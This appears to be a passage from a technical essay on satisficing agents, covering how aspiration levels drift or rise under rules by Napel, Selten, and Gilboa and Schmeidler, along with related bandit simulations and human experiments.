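The agent can settle permanently on a suboptimal policy only if the satisfaction level $\sigma$ is no higher than the value of the second-best policy. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner note that in this case no learner can both have constant $\sigma$-regret and reliably converge to the best policy. To be sure of finding the best policy, it would have to keep trying inferior ones, some of which fall below $\sigma$. Satisficing and maximizing thus lead to different amounts of exploration, even though the algorithm follows the best policy it knows whenever it stops exploring.

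SAT-UCRL never changes the satisfaction level $\sigma$. If it later estimates that a policy exceeds $\sigma$, it follows that policy instead of exploring further. The level therefore doesn't drift, but the algorithm maximizes for as long as it keeps failing.

All these guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can recover from every mistake. A robot that can break something beyond repair violates this assumption. For such a robot, trying every action in every state would be dangerous even if the standard were easy to meet.

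### Letting the standard follow experience

Economists have studied agents that revise their aspirations after each result. In a model by Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), two players repeatedly play a simple game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player repeats an action if its last payoff met their aspiration, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations move toward the payoffs received and occasionally change at random. If aspirations adapt slowly and random changes are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

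Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, states the updating rule as a weighted average:

$$e_{\text{new}}=w\,e_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\,G,$$

where $G$ is the latest return and $w$ is between 0 and 1. With $w=0.9$, an agent that starts with an aspiration of 9 and always receives 8 has an aspiration of $8+0.9^n$ after $n$ returns. This is about 8.35 after ten returns and 8.10 after 22. In the end, any steady return satisfies the agent, whatever it originally needed.

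Napel applies the rule to a bargaining game. One player proposes either an equal split, which gives both players 2, or an unequal one, which gives the proposer 3 and the other player 1. The other player can reject the unequal split, in which case both get 0. Without random changes, the players' aspirations always converge to the payoffs they receive, and the players then repeat the same actions forever. Depending on where they start, one player may keep proposing the unequal split while the other keeps rejecting it, with both satisfied to get 0 in every round.

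Occasional random changes in aspirations prevent this outcome from lasting. If one player's aspiration jumps above 0, that player becomes dissatisfied and is likely to change their action, which can lead to a division that satisfies both. In a simulation with $w=0.8$ and each player's aspiration changing randomly about once every 20 rounds, the players got nothing in only 1.5 percent of rounds. The random changes help because they disrupt bad patterns of play more easily than good ones, not because they restore any original standard.

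The averaging rule also lowers the aspiration in the same way whether failures come from bad luck or an impossible standard. Suppose a contestant in the game show always passes after a win and starts with an aspiration of 9. After seven straight losses, the aspiration is $8+0.9^7\approx8.48$, so a policy of always taking the smaller prize, which has an expected return of 8.5, is now good enough. About one contestant in 128 will lose the first seven games, although their chances have not changed. If the contestant switches to that policy, its returns will keep the aspiration near 8.5, and nothing corrects the drift from 9.

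The problem remains even if the aspiration exactly matches the long-run average. *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994), which uses a related model, requires aspirations to be consistent with the average payoffs that the players' behavior produces. In the game show, always passing meets this requirement with an aspiration of 9, and always taking meets it with an aspiration of 8.5, so an aspiration that comes from the agent's own behavior can't be used to judge whether that behavior is good enough.

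Sometimes an agent should aim higher after a failure, as when the household orders more apples because its stock is low. But suppose the market never has more than 20 apples, one fewer than the household eats in a week. The stock then falls by one apple a week, so the order rises from 21 to 26 and stays there. The robot has become a maximizer, buying everything the market has every week, even though its standard has not drifted.

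The averaging condition for planned changes of aspiration avoids both problems only while the original aspiration is feasible. If even the best policy falls short of that aspiration, the agent has to break the condition, and the designer has to decide how it does so.

### Rules that aim higher

Some rules raise the aspiration after success. If a contestant with an aspiration of 8.6 adds 0.1 whenever a policy can meet the higher level, the aspiration climbs to 9, the feasible maximum. A rule that responds to single returns can raise it above that maximum. If the contestant adopts the highest return so far as the new threshold for the expected return, the first prize of 10 sets a threshold that no policy can meet.

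The economist Reinhard Selten developed a more careful procedure, aspiration adaptation theory, with Heinz Sauermann. In a lecture, Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, describes a decision maker with several goals that have no common measure, such as profit and market share. Each goal has a scale of possible aspiration levels, and the decision maker ranks the goals by urgency. The procedure is as follows:

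1. If the current combination of aspirations is not feasible, lower one of them step by step until it is.
2. Raise the most urgent aspiration by one step if the result is feasible. If it is not, try the next most urgent.
3. Repeat the second step until no aspiration can rise any further, then carry out the plan.

Suppose a firm sets goals for profit and market share, both measured in steps, and a combination is feasible if the steps add up to no more than 6. The firm regards profit as more urgent. If it starts with goals of 3 for profit and 1 for market share, it raises the profit goal to 5 and stops. If it starts with 1 and 4, it stops at 2 and 4. If it starts with 5 and 4, which is infeasible, and market share is the goal it lowers first, it lowers that goal to 1 and keeps profit at 5.

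The result depends on the starting point, and the firm never compares 5 and 1 with 2 and 4. In this sense the procedure does not optimize. But the firm stops only when it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on the other, whereas Simon's house owner would stop at the first satisfactory combination. With a single goal, Selten's procedure would reach the highest feasible level on the scale. His decision maker therefore differs from a maximizer because it has several goals and refuses to trade them off.

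Gilboa and Schmeidler show that an agent with one goal can become a maximizer without knowing what is feasible. Their agent evaluates an option by adding up how far its past results exceeded or missed the aspiration, which for a repeated bandit problem is the same as the RS value. They call an updating rule realistic if the new aspiration is almost always an average of the old one and the best average result so far:

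$$e_{\text{new}}=w\,e_{\text{old}}+(1-w)\max_i E_i.$$

Napel's rule uses the agent's latest return where the realistic rule uses $\max_i E_i$. If a contestant has tried both policies many times and now always takes the smaller prize, their aspiration would be near 8.5 under Napel's rule. Under the realistic rule, their aspiration would move toward 9, the better policy's average return, and they would become dissatisfied.

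A realistic agent could still settle too early if it hasn't tried the best option enough times to judge it. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore also require the rule to be ambitious, in one of two ways. The first is to start with an aspiration so high that every option falls short and the agent tries them all. If the starting aspiration is high enough, the agent eventually chooses only options with the highest expected utility, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The second is to keep raising the aspiration, at intervals and indefinitely, to a fixed amount above the best average. Gilboa and Schmeidler report that the agent then eventually maximizes expected utility with probability 1, whatever the payoff distributions.

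This result depends on the agent treating its options as unrelated. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* applies the same updating rule to an agent whose experience with one act also affects how it evaluates similar acts. Optimality then fails in general. For one class of similarity functions, the agent ends up choosing only acts at the ends of the available range, without maximizing its payoff. This may happen because a disappointing result from one act also lowers the agent's evaluation of similar acts, so the least similar act looks best.

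RS also becomes a maximizer when only the best option can meet its aspiration level, and *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* tests how well this works. In simulations where two options succeeded with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, RS was choosing the better option in nearly every run after a million rounds. With 100 options, RS found the best one faster than policy satisficing and two optimizing methods. Policy satisficing did badly because it kept choosing at random until an option met the high aspiration level.

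The paper concedes that knowing such an aspiration level in advance is a kind of cheating. A high aspiration level can also slow learning. In two of the three artificial data sets in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, agents with the "optimal" level took longer to settle on their best-known option than agents with a slightly lower level.

A designer can build a maximizer from several agents that each aim only to meet their own aspiration level, by repeatedly resetting those levels. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* suggests giving the agents increasing levels. If one agent succeeds and the next fails, the best achievable average lies between their levels, and a new set of levels within that range can narrow it further. Ten agents with evenly spaced levels reduce the range to one eleventh each time, so six repetitions would locate the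 best average between 0 and 1 to within a millionth.

### How people revise their goals

Selten reports two experiments on aspiration adaptation. In the first, participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. In the second, they managed a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Participants could choose their own goals and aspiration levels, and a computer showed them whether a combination was feasible and whether they could improve it. They ended up with more than one goal in 92 percent of periods in the first experiment and 91 percent in the second.

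Most changes in aspirations followed the theory. Participants tended to raise exactly one aspiration when their combination of aspirations was feasible and could be improved, and to lower exactly one when it was infeasible. In the monopoly task, participants tended to earn more if their goals covered profit, investment in quality and brand awareness. The most successful participant had goals for all three in every period and earned more than 94 percent of the maximum possible profit.

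The financial task also had a control group that chose investments directly, without setting goals. As periods passed without a crisis, these participants took more and more risk, although they had learned nothing new about how bad a crisis would be. Participants who set goals kept their risk steadier. An explicit standard can thus protect against drift that comes from repeated success rather than repeated failure.

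People may pass such habits on to the programs they write. Rosenfeld and Kraus had computer science students write programs for the television search and for a monopoly problem, and graded them on performance. Both problems had optimal solutions, but most of the more than one hundred programs used simpler strategies. *Modeling agents based on aspiration adaptation theory* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2012) reports key elements of Selten's theory in most of the programs and people studied, including in negotiations over five or six issues.

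*Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports laboratory experiments in which participants faced a bandit problem with an assigned aspiration level. Participants with a high level explored less, and more narrowly, than those with a moderate one. The RS rule predicts the opposite when no familiar option meets the level, so it does not reliably describe how people respond to failure.

These experiments do not test how well the formal definitions work under repeated failure. Selten's participants could ask the computer what was feasible, so they did not have to work out whether a disappointing result was bad luck or a sign of an impossible goal. They could also choose and replace their goals, so a lower aspiration could just as easily be a sensible correction as drift. A direct test would fix the original standard, vary whether any policy can meet it, and record what the agent accepts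 after a long series of failures.
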